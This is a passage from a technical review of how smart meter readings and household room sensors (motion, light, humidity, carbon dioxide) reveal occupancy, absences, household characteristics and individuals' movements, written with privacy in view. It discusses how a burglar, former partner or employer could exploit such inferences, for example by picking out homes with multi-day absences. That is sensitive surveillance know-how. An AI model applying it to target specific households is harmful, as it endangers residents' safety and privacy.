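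Liang and Wang trained a much larger model on coarser data from the five homes, averaged over each hour. It combines a transformer with a recurrent network that reads the series forwards and backwards. It was 91.7% accurate on homes that were occupied 79.6% of the time. They don't report an MCC, but their precision and recall imply one of about 0.7. The same figures imply that the model found nearly three-quarters of the empty hours and was right about five times in six when it labelled an hour empty.

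Liang and Wang's result is strong for hourly data, but they pooled the homes before splitting the data into ten parts for testing, so the model was trained on other data from the same homes it was tested on. The test therefore doesn't show how well the model works on new households, although they present it as one model for many kinds of household. The inputs also included current, voltage and phase shift, which many household meters don't report.

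Classifiers are less useful in homes they were not trained on. Batra and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on four of the Swiss homes and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each home. The classifiers tended to label the new home occupied all the time. This gave them high accuracy, since the homes were mostly occupied, but made them nearly useless for deciding when to switch off the heating.

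### Half-hourly readings and no labels

Electricity suppliers usually have neither one-second readings nor occupancy labels. In *Exploring zero-training algorithms for occupancy detection based on smart meter measurements*, Becker and Kleiminger designed methods that need neither, using one reading every half hour.

The simplest method keeps a running average of the home's power, in which each new reading has a weight of 5%. It labels the home occupied whenever the current reading is at or above this average. About half of the average's weight comes from the last seven hours, so the average falls during an absence, which makes the next burst of activity easier to detect. Another method uses a hidden Markov model with two states, occupied and empty. Rather than train it, Becker and Kleiminger assumed that a home is empty for nine hours a day, with one departure and one return, and that readings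 below the home's mean usually come from an empty home.

They compared these methods with Chen's algorithm and with trained classifiers, here a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote).

| Data | Accuracy of always answering "home" | Accuracy of the running average | MCC, running average | MCC, Chen's algorithm | MCC, random forest with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Canadian home, one month | 65% | 90% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
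| Chen's two homes, three weeks | 77% | 91% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Five Swiss homes | 82% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.17 | Undefined |

In the first two datasets, a simple rule of a few lines of code did better than a classifier trained on labels from the home. In the Swiss homes, it did far worse than always answering "home". Much of this is probably because the rule labels a home empty whenever a reading falls below its running average, which happens even in a home that is almost always occupied. The hidden Markov model, which also scored 0.20 there, has a nine-hour working day built into it. These methods suit homes that people leave every day, and without labels an outsider can't be sure which homes those are.

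An outsider who knows something about a person's routine can use it as a starting point for inferring when they are present. In *PresenceSense*, Jin, Jia and colleagues (2014) began with a rough working schedule for an office worker and refined it in rounds, training classifiers each time on the previous round's answers. Their method needs roughly one power reading a minute from the equipment at the person's desk.

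Absences of several days are a different problem, since anyone at home for that long would use appliances at some point. Brilland, Matheron and colleagues (2023), in *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption*, looked for absences of at least three days in half-hourly readings from French homes. Their algorithm splits two years of readings into periods with a consistent pattern of consumption, then marks a period as vacant if consumption varies unusually little. The algorithm reached an F1 of 0.90. Using average consumption instead of variation gave 0.77, presumably because heating or a water heater can keep consumption up in an empty home.

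But Brilland and colleagues had no record of when anybody was away. They labelled the stretches by looking at the same consumption curves, and excluded 24 of the 140 homes because labelling them would have been too arbitrary. The 0.90 therefore measures how well the algorithm agrees with a person reading the curve in the easier homes. It is probably a good guide to how well the algorithm detects obvious holidays, but a poor guide for a home where the heating stays on and a relative comes in to feed the cat.

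### Where accuracy stands in 2026

The main reported figures have changed little in a decade. Chen's algorithm reached 90.6% in Home B in 2013. Feng et al. (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Building Occupancy Detection Using AMI Data*, cite an earlier result of around 90% on a large-scale dataset. Becker and Kleiminger's running average reached 91% on Chen's two homes without labels, and Liang and Wang's model reached 91.7% on the Swiss homes. These figures come from different data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Newer models can still outperform others on the same data. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *ABODE-Net*, report that their deep network, which learns which features to weight most heavily, significantly outperformed the other models they tested on two widely used datasets.

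The figures are also hard to improve on because few homes have records of when people were actually there. Most of these results come from the same two American and five Swiss homes. *Occupancy detection of residential buildings using smart meter data* (Razavi, Gharipour and colleagues, 2019) is unusual in covering more than 5,000 households over 18 months. Lentzas and Vrakas (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Non-Intrusive Home Absence Detection*, found no suitable dataset that combined appliance readings with real absences, so they inserted artificial outings into the British UK-DALE data. A good score on that data shows that a model can detect the absences the researchers invented, but real absences may be messier.

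Recent work has turned to evidence other than electricity use. Mahmud, Bensaali and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal feature fusion and ensemble learning for non-intrusive occupancy monitoring*, argue that classifying occupancy well depends on real-world factors beyond electricity use. Schaffer, Vera-Valdés and Marszal-Pomianowska (2026), in *Non-intrusive hourly occupancy detection in residential buildings*, used water meters instead of electricity data. Their method needed no labels and, when checked against ground truth from Danish households, reliably detected absences longer than three hours. They report that it outperformed leading methods based on electricity meters, and they ran it on more than 2,600 homes. Water has an advantage because few homes have an appliance that draws water all day by itself, as a fridge draws electricity.

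With electricity data alone, a method that suits the home can reasonably be expected to be about 90% accurate if people leave the home regularly. Where somebody is nearly always in, none of the methods here has reliably detected absences without labels from that home. A supplier that applied one method to all its customers would get both reliable and unreliable results, and couldn't easily tell which were which without ground truth.

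### Sleep, pets, air conditioning and timers

Sleep is the largest gap in detection, and researchers mostly fill it with assumptions. Chen's algorithm estimates occupancy from about 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. and infers the rest from the evening. Becker and Kleiminger mark a home as occupied until 9 a.m. if they detect at least an hour of presence between 8 p.m. and midnight. Such rules are usually right and improve the scores, but they don't show whether anyone was home on a particular night. Batra and colleagues tested their method on a flat in Delhi whose only occupant typically went out around midnight and came back after six, and their night rule marked the flat as occupied throughout these absences.

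People who are awake can be just as hard to detect. On the day that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the residents of Home A went 58 minutes without touching any electrical load because they were watching television. The home's power use that morning was much the same between eight and nine, when someone was home, as between ten and eleven, when nobody was. Batra and colleagues found several periods in the Swiss data when an occupied home ran only background loads. They consider this a fundamental limit for any method that infers occupancy from electricity without training. Training doesn't remove the limit either if the readings are the same whether or not anyone is home.

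Air conditioning can make occupancy easier or harder to detect. The Massachusetts residents switched it on and off by hand, which made their presence easier to detect in summer, but the owners of Home A had pets and were less likely to switch it off when they went out. In Delhi, air conditioning ran mainly at night. Chen's algorithm used the previous night's maximum as its threshold, so the threshold was very high and the algorithm labelled the flat empty most of the time. Using the night's median instead improved the results.

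These patterns vary by season within a single home. In Home A, the algorithm missed somebody's presence for 16% of the week in summer and 23% in spring, when there was no air conditioning use to indicate that someone was home. A method tested in one season may therefore need to be tested again in another.

Timers cause the opposite error, because any load that runs by day but not at night exceeds the previous night's thresholds. Examples include a dishwasher on a delayed start and a lamp on a timer to deter burglars. Deleting background loads only helps if the algorithm classifies them correctly, and some loads can be either background or a sign that someone is home. In the Delhi flat, the method learned to ignore the water heater, which the occupant sometimes switched on by hand.

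### Why "empty" is harder to establish than "occupied"

In all three of Chen and colleagues' test weeks, an "occupied" label was right at least 94% of the time. An "empty" label was right 74% of the time in Home B and less than half of the time in Home A. Someone has to turn on a kettle, so a burst of power in the morning is good evidence that someone is there. "Empty" labels are less reliable because electricity use can also be low when residents are asleep or reading.

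Suppose that a home is occupied for 80% of daytime hours, that an empty home is always quiet, and that an occupied one is quiet for one hour in five. After a quiet hour, the chance that the home is empty is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.16), or about 56%. If only one occupied three-hour stretch in 50 is quiet throughout, and the home is empty for 20% of such stretches, three quiet hours raise the chance to about 93%. Inferring with confidence that a home is empty therefore takes several hours of data. This is consistent with the results for absences of more than three hours and of several days, and it means that a short trip to the shops is almost undetectable.

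Errors can also shift toward wrong "empty" labels, as they did in Delhi when the threshold was too high. Lowering the threshold reduces these errors but produces more wrong "occupied" labels, so where to set it depends on whom each kind of error harms.

For a heating system, labelling an occupied home empty is a worse mistake than labelling an empty home occupied, which only wastes energy. A system that followed the algorithm's labels in Home A during the spring week would have turned the heating down for about 39 hours while somebody was home. A courier who wants someone to answer the door, or a person who wants to know whether a former partner is at home, has an easier task because recent activity is good evidence of presence.

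A burglar needs to be confident that a home is empty, and one afternoon of electricity readings from a single home would seldom justify that confidence. Classification errors protect people much less if the burglar has readings from a thousand homes, because the burglar can pick the few where electricity use has stayed low for several days without classifying the rest correctly.

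## What longer reading intervals hide and what they leave

A meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes records the energy used since the last one, which gives the average power for that interval. A 2 kW kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kWh, which adds less to the average as the interval gets longer. The table compares the kettle with a 2 kW water heater that runs for three hours, assuming that the kettle's run falls within one interval and the heater starts on the hour.

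| Reading interval | Added by the kettle | Added by the water heater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2,000 W | 2,000 W |
| 15 minutes | 400 W | 2,000 W |
| 30 minutes | 200 W | 2,000 W |
| 1 hour | 100 W | 2,000 W |
| 1 day | 4 W | 250 W |

A kettle that adds 4 W to a daily average raises it less than an LED lamp left on all day. The water heater still shows up at its full 2,000 W in hourly readings because it runs for each full hour.

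The same arithmetic applies to signs of presence. If someone comes home and doubles the home's power use for five minutes, the average for that hour rises by only about 8% (1/12). If they then keep the lights and television on all evening, every hourly reading is higher until bedtime.

### Short appliance runs

Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, studied how longer intervals affect the detection of steps in power, the first stage of Hart's method. They found that an appliance's detection rate declines once the interval exceeds half the appliance's on-time.

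The limit is about half the length of an appliance's run because each reading averages power over its interval. A reading shows the appliance's full power only if the appliance runs for the whole interval. A run at least twice as long as the interval covers a complete interval no matter when it starts. A run one and a half times as long does so only half the time, and a run shorter than the interval never does. By this rule, a three-minute kettle run needs a reading at least every 90 seconds, and a one-minute microwave run needs one every 30 seconds. A 70-minute washing machine run could in principle allow 35-minute intervals, but the heater is on for only part of the cycle, so the run's recognisable shape disappears at shorter intervals than that.

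*Influence of data granularity on nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (2014) reports that longer reading intervals significantly reduced the share of events detected, but that the sizes of events could still be estimated fairly reliably. *Predicting Socio-Demographic Characteristics from Load Profiles with Varying Time Granularities* (2025), by Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, reports that in Eibl and Engel's 2015 results, little except the use of lighting could still be detected at 15-minute intervals. Lighting probably remains detectable because people leave lamps on for hours.

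Large loads that run for a long time remain recognisable at reading intervals much too long for step detection to pick out a kettle. *Unsupervised Disaggregation of Water Heater Load from Smart Meter Data Processing* (2021) describes a method that needs no labels. It identified water heaters from readings 5 to 15 minutes apart, with a precision generally above 92%. Water heaters are background loads, though, and reveal little about what people are doing.

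### Household characteristics from one week of readings

Some facts about a household don't depend on any single event. *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a classifier could infer eight such facts as the reading interval grew from 15 minutes to seven days. The data covered 1,589 suburban households in Upper Austria over a year, of which 1,208 had records complete enough to use. The households' answers to a questionnaire served as ground truth.

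The researchers cut each home's year into 52 weeks and added up neighbouring readings to produce longer intervals. A week has 672 readings at 15 minutes, 168 at one hour, seven at one day and one at seven days. From each week they calculated 35 features, such as evening consumption, the lowest reading and the share of time above 1 kW. They trained classifiers on weeks from all seasons, then tested them on individual weeks from a separate set. The main classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

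The eight attributes were having more than two residents, living in an apartment, living in a "split house" (the study's term), having more than 100 square metres of floor space, owning the home, heating with a heat pump, having a sauna and having a swimming pool. The table covers the four with the clearest published scores. The accuracy columns are estimates derived from the MCCs, assuming the classifier is equally accurate for homes with and without the attribute.

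| Attribute | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | MCC at 15 minutes | Implied accuracy | MCC at the longest intervals | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two residents | 51% | 0.57 | 78% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 60% to 70% |
| Over 100 square metres | 69% | 0.60 to 0.65 | 82% to 84% | About 0.36 | 69% |
| Heat pump heating | 67% | 0.60 to 0.65 | 81% to 84% | About 0.36 | 69% |
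| Apartment | 77% | 0.60 to 0.65 | 83% to 86% | About 0.36 | 71% |

With 15-minute readings, the classifier was about 27 percentage points more accurate than the base rate for the number of residents, and between 6 and 17 points more accurate for the other three. At the longest intervals, most of that advantage was gone. The readings still carried some information, because an MCC of 0.36 means the classifier recognised many of the small homes as well as the large ones.

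Lengthening the reading interval from 15 minutes to one hour caused very little of the loss. The MCC for more than two residents fell only from 0.57 to 0.54, even though hourly data have a quarter as many readings. Most of the decline came between two hours and a day, as the readings became too coarse to separate morning from evening and then day from night. Scores hardly changed between one day and seven days. Some attributes departed from this pattern. Scores for swimming pools dropped sharply between 6 and 12 hours, while those for saunas rose slightly over that range and then fell at 24 hours.

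Home size could still be inferred well at longer intervals because a large home tends to use more electricity all the time. At most intervals, the most informative feature for floor space was the lowest reading in the working week, which reflects the background load. With one reading per week, the classifier had only the week's total.

The flat stretch beyond one day may partly come from the choice of features. Earlier researchers designed them for half-hourly data, and many, such as evening consumption, cannot be calculated from daily readings. Features designed for daily data, such as the pattern of high and low days within a week, might reveal more, and Radovanovic and colleagues suggest this as future work.

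They treat the stability at reading intervals of up to one hour as an opportunity, since a company could collect hourly data and analyse it just as well. The same result means that switching from 15-minute to hourly readings gives almost no protection to a household that wants to keep its size and composition private.

### How far these scores apply to a stranger's home

Radovanovic and colleagues describe an outsider who trains a model on one set of homes and then uses it to classify a home outside that set. Their test may have been easier than this task. They held out 10% of the weekly records and don't mention keeping each home's weeks together. If they drew the weeks at random, nearly every home in the test also contributed other weeks to training, with the same answers attached. A classifier could then score well partly by recognising a particular home's consumption. The measured effect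 of the reading interval is probably more reliable than the scores, although finer readings may also make a home easier to recognise.

The 2025 paper found the same two flat stretches, but it used the same homes, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. The 2026 study mainly adds other classifiers and ways of calculating features, which show that the decline occurs with more than one method. For heat pumps, apartments and large homes, the MCC of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, fell from about 0.6 to 0.37.

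In earlier work on Irish homes, Beckel and colleagues used half-hourly readings from several thousand households and reported accuracies above 70% for most characteristics. But a method can reach 70% accuracy by giving every home the same answer, if that answer is right for 70% of them. The 2025 paper cites MCCs from their 2014 work of only 0.34 for a family home, 0.18 for a large home and 0.20 for the type of house, compared with up to 0.65 for its own method on similar labels at the same interval.

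Radovanovic and colleagues attribute the improvement to their method. They trained on a whole year, while Beckel and colleagues trained and tested on the same single week. More training data and a stronger classifier could well account for much of the improvement, but the datasets also come from different countries and their labels differ. If Beckel and colleagues used only one week from each home, no home could appear in both training and testing, so their lower scores may be closer to what an outsider would achieve with unfamiliar homes.

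Income is harder to infer than the size of a home. According to the 2025 paper, Viegas and colleagues predicted the presence of children with over 70% accuracy, but household income and education with only about 60%. An outsider can therefore use half-hourly data to describe a household roughly, though some details are much less certain than others.

### Whole days away

A day with nobody home is also visible even in a single daily reading. The median Austrian home in the 2026 study used about 12 kWh a day. If the background loads in such a home average 100 W, it uses only 2.4 kWh on an empty day. An afternoon out, by contrast, might change the day's total by less than a load of washing does.

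Background loads make even this harder in practice. In *Unsupervised Holiday Detection from Low-resolution Smart Metering Data* (2018), Eibl, Burkhart and Engel searched 15-minute readings from 869 households in Upper Austria over 395 days for "holidays", which they defined as whole days with nobody home. They had no record of when anyone was away, so they tried methods that need no labels.

Eibl and colleagues first adapted the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, counting a day as a holiday if no reading between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. exceeded the highest reading between 1 and 4 a.m. This rule misses most holidays because the daytime period is much longer than the night-time one. If an empty home's readings only fluctuate at random around a constant level, the highest has an 85% chance of falling in the 17 daytime hours rather than the three night-time hours, and the rule then labels the home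 occupied. Eibl and colleagues therefore allowed daytime readings to exceed the night's maximum by up to 100 W.

They also trained a classifier for each home to tell its night readings from its day readings. If the classifier labelled both the day and the night of a date as night, they counted the date as a holiday. Over all the homes, this method and the 100 W rule found similar numbers of holidays, but the numbers for individual homes could differ enormously. At least one method must be wrong about those homes, but without ground truth there was no way to tell which.

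The results showed more holidays in summer, as expected, but Eibl and colleagues point out that heating in winter and pool equipment in summer could also produce a seasonal pattern. In their follow-up, *Insights into Unsupervised Holiday Detection from Low-Resolution Smart Metering Data* (2019), they inspected the results by eye and found many cases where the method's assumptions failed. They proposed a simpler rule that in principle avoids these failures but needs some manual adjustment for each household.

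Longer absences should be easier to detect. In the half-hourly French data described earlier, Brilland and colleagues' best classifier did far better than random guessing, which had an F1 of 0.15. But in 22 of their 140 homes, the step that divides the record into stretches failed to isolate at least one absence that was visible in the curve, so the classifier could not find it.

So 15-minute and half-hourly readings contain information about days away, but automatic methods do not extract it reliably from every home. A person looking at one home's chart may do better than an algorithm applied to thousands. Eibl and colleagues mention that larger-scale analysis could help find illegal second homes in tourist areas by looking for households with many holidays. Their results suggest that a list made this way would contain quite a few mistakes.

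### Swimming pools

A pool's filter pump draws several hundred watts and runs at regular times through the warm months. Few other loads show that pattern over a whole summer of 15-minute readings, although almost anything could explain a single reading.

Ferner, Eibl and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to find homes with pools (*Pool detection from smart metering data with convolutional neural networks*, 2019). They first turned each home's year of 15-minute readings into an image, with one column for each day and one row for each quarter of an hour, so a pump that runs from ten until four all summer appears as a rectangle.

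Of the 869 homes, 64 had a pool. The network found 41 of them and wrongly flagged 16 other homes. Its accuracy was 95.5%, only about three percentage points better than always answering "no pool", but its MCC works out at about 0.65. For nearly half of the 23 pools it missed, a person could not see a rectangle either. Ferner and colleagues suggest that those owners may not have been running their pumps.

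Some swimming pools can still be detected when the interval is much longer than 15 minutes. In *Detecting Swimming Pools in 15-Minute Load Data*, Burkhart, Unterweger and colleagues (2018) used a hand-designed method on 843 homes and reached a precision of 68.5%. When they lengthened the interval in steps to eight hours, they found fewer of the pools, but the precision stayed about the same. A tax office or a burglar with eight-hourly data would therefore have a shorter list of suspected pools, but each home on it would be about as likely to have one.

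The 2026 study by Radovanovic and colleagues gave the classifier only one summer week of readings. At 15-minute intervals, its precision for pools was 63% and its accuracy was 81%, which together imply an MCC of about 0.55. Ferner and colleagues' precision was somewhat higher, at 72%, although only 7% of their homes had pools, compared with 27% in the 2026 study, and high precision is harder to achieve when pools are rare. Although the samples differ, the result fits the expectation that a full year of readings is more informative than a week.

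### What many days of data can recover

Pooling days makes regular use easier to detect because irregular use averages out. Suppose a kettle adds 100 W to the hour from seven to eight every weekday, while everything else in that hour varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 300 W. On a single day, that variation hides the kettle. Over 100 weekdays, the uncertainty in the average for that hour falls to 300/√100, or 30 W, and the extra 100 W starts to stand out. The average still doesn't show that the appliance is a kettle, but it shows that the household's day tends to start around that time.

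Collecting readings over more days cannot recover detail finer than the reading interval. A daily reading is the same whether someone boils a kettle at seven or at nine, and even ten years of daily readings would not reveal the time. They could still show that a household uses less energy on weekdays or goes away every August.

*Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in the Smart Grid* (2014) examines the same trade-off for income. It assumes that a home's readings follow a distribution that depends on its income level, and fits the distributions to American survey data. Within one hour of measurement, a home has very little privacy in the model when readings are frequent and much more when they are further apart. According to the paper, privacy should fall again if measurement continues past an hour.

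The model treats successive readings as independent, so it overstates the value of frequent readings. A home's power use at one second is nearly the same as at the next, so 3,600 readings in an hour amount to far fewer than 3,600 independent observations. Readings from different days resemble each other less, so the point about longer measurement is better supported.

How soon longer reading intervals hide something depends on how long it lasts and how often it recurs. A single use of a kettle disappears first. A regular departure for work can still be visible in hourly data, as Liang and Wang's occupancy results suggest, but daily readings remove its timing. A fortnight's absence and the size of a home can show up even in weekly totals. The evidence is better for attributes than for schedules, because none of these studies measured how accurately a household's usual hours can be recovered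 as the interval grows.

### Whether "coarse" means safe

Whether a reading interval is coarse depends on the inference. Researchers who separate the electricity use of individual appliances regard 15 minutes as coarse, because a kettle's whole run fits inside one reading. But 15 minutes is fine enough to infer when a household goes to work, because a nine-hour absence covers 36 readings.

Longer intervals do protect against some uses. A former partner would learn little from a daily total about whether someone has just come home, and an employer who sees only weekly totals could not work out when a remote worker gets up. Longer intervals can also make a home harder to locate. Ferner and colleagues cite work by Chen et al. (2016) that used generation data to locate 14 solar-powered homes to within 500 metres with one-second readings, but only to within 28 kilometres with one-minute readings.

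A person who asks for daily readings should also check whether "daily" means how often the meter records or how often it sends data. According to Ferner and colleagues, Austrian meters record every 15 minutes and by default send the data once a day. The delay hides what is happening in the home now, but the supplier still receives 96 readings for each day, which show the household's routine.

How long the data are kept and how many homes they cover matter as much as the interval. An outsider can learn almost nothing about a home's residents from a single daily reading, but a year of them could show that consumption drops sharply for two weeks in summer. With such records from thousands of homes, an outsider like the burglar described earlier could pick out the clearest cases, so even coarse data can be harmful.

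## Inference from temperature, humidity, light, motion and carbon dioxide

An electricity meter records much the same usage whether a home is empty or somebody is reading there by daylight. Sensors in the room often give different readings when somebody is there, because a person breathes, gives off heat and moisture, and gets up now and then. Many people own such sensors without having set out to buy them. *Wer wohnt eigentlich in deinen Daten*, a 2026 brochure from Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen, the consumer advice centre of the German state of Saxony, lists them in radiator thermostats, light switches, air purifiers and smoke alarms.

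### Motion and light

Most household motion sensors respond to changes in infrared radiation, so they react within about a second when a warm body crosses their field of view. This makes them good for timing arrivals. They don't detect a person who lies still, and a cat or a moving patch of sunlight can trigger them. To cover periods of stillness, software usually treats a room as occupied for some minutes after the last movement, so it detects departures late.

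A light sensor also responds at once when someone switches on a lamp, but the change is easy to find only when the room is otherwise dark. By day, clouds and blinds can change the reading more than a lamp does. People also forget to switch lamps off. The Saxon brochure has an example chart of light levels in three rooms, in which a man called Paul comes home from work and leaves the hall light on for four hours. Someone who knows the sensor is in a hall will suspect a forgotten lamp, because few people spend four hours there, but without the room's name the same curve could show an evening in the living room.

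### Temperature and humidity

A seated adult gives off roughly 100 W of heat, of which about 70 W warms the air and surfaces directly. In a room holding 36 cubic metres of air, 70 W would raise the air temperature by about 1°C in ten minutes if nothing else absorbed the heat. Walls and furniture absorb most of it, so the real rise is much smaller, and a radiator or a sunny window can easily hide it.

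The same adult adds around 50 grams of water an hour to the air through breath and skin. In that room, this would raise relative humidity by about eight percentage points in an hour if ventilation and soft furnishings removed none of the moisture. A shower or a boiling pan causes a much faster rise, and drying laundry can keep humidity high for hours with nobody there.

Relative humidity also depends on temperature, because warm air can hold more water. Warming a room from 18°C to 20°C lowers its relative humidity from 50% to about 45% without removing any water. A heating schedule can therefore produce the same fall in humidity as an open window. The temperature reading usually distinguishes the two, since an open window cools the room in winter. In one of the brochure's scenes, a woman opens her bathroom window in the morning and both readings fall. Somebody looking at the data could conclude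 that a person is awake and airing the room.

### Carbon dioxide

The air that people breathe out contains about 4% carbon dioxide, roughly a hundred times the outdoor level. In a closed room it builds up according to a simple balance:

$$V\frac{dC}{dt} = nG - Q(C - C_{\text{out}})$$

V is the volume of air in the room, in cubic metres. C is the fraction of that air that is carbon dioxide, and t is time in hours. n is the number of people in the room, and G is the volume of carbon dioxide each person emits per hour. Q is the volume of fresh air that enters per hour, and C_out is the outdoor fraction of carbon dioxide, a little over 400 parts per million (ppm). The left-hand side is the rate at which the amount of carbon dioxide in the room changes. People add nG, and ventilation removes Q(C − C_out). The equation assumes that the air mixes evenly and that all the incoming air comes from outdoors.

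Once the carbon dioxide level stops changing, the left-hand side is zero and the rise above the outdoor level is nG/Q. If one person emits 18 litres (0.018 cubic metres) an hour and the room receives 36 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, the rise is 0.018/36 = 0.0005, or 500 ppm. Two people would raise the level by 1,000 ppm.

The carbon dioxide level changes gradually after someone enters or leaves a room. The gap between the current level and the final one shrinks by about 63% in one time constant, V/Q, where V is the volume of air in the room and Q is the ventilation rate. A room that holds 36 cubic metres of air and is ventilated at 36 cubic metres per hour has a time constant of one hour. The table shows the excess over the outdoor level after one person enters a freshly aired room, and after that person leaves once the level is steady.

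| Time elapsed | Excess after arrival | Excess after departure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 77 ppm | 423 ppm |
| 30 minutes | 197 ppm | 303 ppm |
| 1 hour | 316 ppm | 184 ppm |
| 2 hours | 432 ppm | 68 ppm |
| 3 hours | 475 ppm | 25 ppm |

Suppose a program labels the room occupied whenever the excess is above 100 ppm. It would notice the arrival after about 13 minutes and the departure after more than an hour and a half. Looking at the slope as well as the level is much faster, because the level starts to fall as soon as the person leaves. Rearranging the balance gives an estimate of the number of people at any moment:

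$$n = \frac{V\frac{dC}{dt} + Q(C - C_{\text{out}})}{G}$$

An outsider wouldn't usually know the room's volume, V, or its ventilation rate, Q. But they can estimate the ratio Q/V from how fast the carbon dioxide level falls when the room is empty, using data from a few ordinary departures. They then only need to guess V to estimate Q.

Ventilation causes the most confusion, because two people with twice the fresh air produce the same steady level as one person. If the single occupant opens a window and fresh air rises to 180 cubic metres an hour, the excess falls towards 100 ppm with a time constant of 12 minutes, reaching about 274 ppm after ten minutes. It would also fall if the person left with the window shut, but clearly more slowly, to 423 ppm in the same time. People emit different amounts depending on their size and activity, and gas hobs and dogs add carbon dioxide.

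Carbon dioxide can be the most useful of the five measurements for detecting a person who sits still. In Farjadnia and colleagues' tests, one model could not detect absences without carbon dioxide data.

### Tests with only temperature and humidity

Morgner and colleagues tested how much an outsider could infer from temperature and humidity alone. In 2016 and 2017 they measured three office-like rooms of about 14, 17 and 31 square metres. They recorded almost 90 hours of readings with 36 participants, including 40 hours with a person in the room. Each participant was alone and followed instructions to read, stand, walk about or work on a laptop. The windows stayed shut and the radiators stayed at a constant setting.

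The researchers used 12 sensors, each taking a reading about every four seconds, and evaluated each sensor separately. They split the readings into three-minute windows, calculated features such as the mean and range, and classified the windows with naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers. Each category had the same number of windows, so random guessing would be right half the time for presence and a quarter of the time for the four activities.

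| Question | Guessing | Worst sensor | Best sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone there? | 50% | 66.8% | 93.5% |
| Reading, standing, walking or laptop work? | 25% | 23.9% | 56.8% |
| Sitting, standing or walking? | 33.3% | 31.8% | 81.0% |
| Standing or walking? | 50% | 53.3% | 95.1% |
| Reading or laptop work? | 50% | 54.2% | 76.6% |

The presence results are strong for two ordinary measurements. If the errors were split evenly between "present" and "absent", the Matthews correlation coefficient would be about 0.87 for the best sensor and 0.34 for the worst. All 12 sensors beat guessing by a statistically significant margin when detecting presence, but only eight did when identifying the four activities.

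Accuracy depended heavily on where the sensor was placed. In every room, the sensor that detected presence most accurately hung from the middle of the ceiling. A household thermostat is normally on a wall or radiator, so the middle of the accuracy range is a better guide than the top to what its data would reveal. Accuracy was also higher on average in smaller rooms, as one would expect if the same heat and moisture go into less air.

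For presence, Morgner and colleagues tested on different days and participants from those used for training, so the method worked on new people in a room it had been trained on. When they trained on the best sensor in one room and tested in another, a few combinations still detected presence better than chance, but most did not. No combination recognised activities significantly better than chance. They suggest that the small amount of data may explain this, and that training on many rooms might solve it. That is plausible, but rooms also differ in volume, draughts and heating, so the same person affects the sensor readings differently in each.

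The study considered an outsider who runs an office building, a hotel or a dormitory and can record training data in a room much like the target. It did not test two similar rooms, though using training data from one for the other should be easier than doing so between rooms of quite different sizes. Homes would be harder for other reasons. People open windows, cook and have visitors, and a thermostat that sends a reading every five minutes gives at most one reading per three-minute window.

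### Why several weak sensors work better than one

In the invented morning, the motion sensor detected movement in the hall at 07:48 but could not show whether the resident left for work or went back to bed. A carbon dioxide sensor in the bedroom can distinguish the two. Suppose the bedroom is the room in the carbon dioxide example, its door stays shut, and the excess was 500 ppm when the resident got up at 07:02. By 07:48 it has fallen to about 232 ppm. An hour later it is about 85 ppm if the resident went out and about 400 ppm if the resident went back to bed. The real difference would be smaller because a sleeping person emits less carbon dioxide.

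The same reasoning applies to other pairs of events that one sensor confuses.

| What happens in the room | Motion | Light | Carbon dioxide | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads by a lamp | Rare | On | Rises, then levels off | Rises slightly |
| Someone goes out and leaves the lamp on | Stops | On | Falls over hours | Falls slightly |
| Someone opens a window in winter and stays | Occasional | No change | Falls within minutes | Falls within minutes |
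| A cat crosses the empty room | Brief | No change | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Someone sleeps | Rare | Off | Stays high | Hardly changes |

In every column, at least two of these events are hard to tell apart, but no two rows are the same. Adding a sensor helps most when it responds to a different physical trace from the existing sensors. For example, a second motion sensor beside the first would also miss a sleeping person.

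Probability can be used to combine evidence from several sensors. As an example with invented rates, suppose a room is as likely to be occupied as empty, and for half an hour there is no motion, the lamp is on and carbon dioxide does not fall. A half-hour without motion occurs 40% of the time when the room is occupied and 95% when it is empty, which favours "empty" by a factor of about 2.4. The lamp is on 80% of the time when the room is occupied and 20% when it is empty, which favours "occupied" by a factor of 4. The carbon dioxide reading occurs 90% of the time when the room is occupied and 10% when it is empty, which favours "occupied" by a factor of 9. Combining the three factors gives odds of about 15 to 1 that someone is there, or a probability of 94%, compared with 80% from the lamp alone.

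Multiplying the evidence from several sensors is valid only if their errors are independent. An open window lowers carbon dioxide, humidity and temperature together. If each drop alone favours "someone left" by a factor of 3, multiplying them gives 27, although all three may have one cause and should count for little more than one reading. A model can learn such correlations from examples, including public motion and door sensor records that researchers have labelled with daily activities.

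Background material for a simulation game from Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen also treats the combination and interpretation of the data as more important than any single measurement. Interpretation can add errors as well as remove them. Whoever sets the probabilities, or just looks at the curves, decides which explanations to consider.

### From room counts to named people

Room sensors record somebody's presence but not their identity. Kurze (2024) points out in *From Simple Sensors to Complex Context* that place and time together often hint at who the person is. This matters especially in offices, where each room may belong to a known employee and occupancy sensors have already caused disputes.

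In *Non-Invasive User Tracking via Passive Sensing* (2014), Wang and Tague tested whether counts of people per room are enough to follow individuals around a building. Building managers use such counts to control heating and ventilation, and many had regarded them as harmless because they contain no names.

Room counts can be used with knowledge of people's habits to infer who moved between rooms. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a meeting room. The count there falls from two to one, and the count in Ana's office rises from zero to one. Either of them could have walked there. If both are equally likely to leave, and 60% of Ana's moves from the meeting room are to her own office while 5% of Ben's are to Ana's office, the odds are 12 to 1 that it was Ana.

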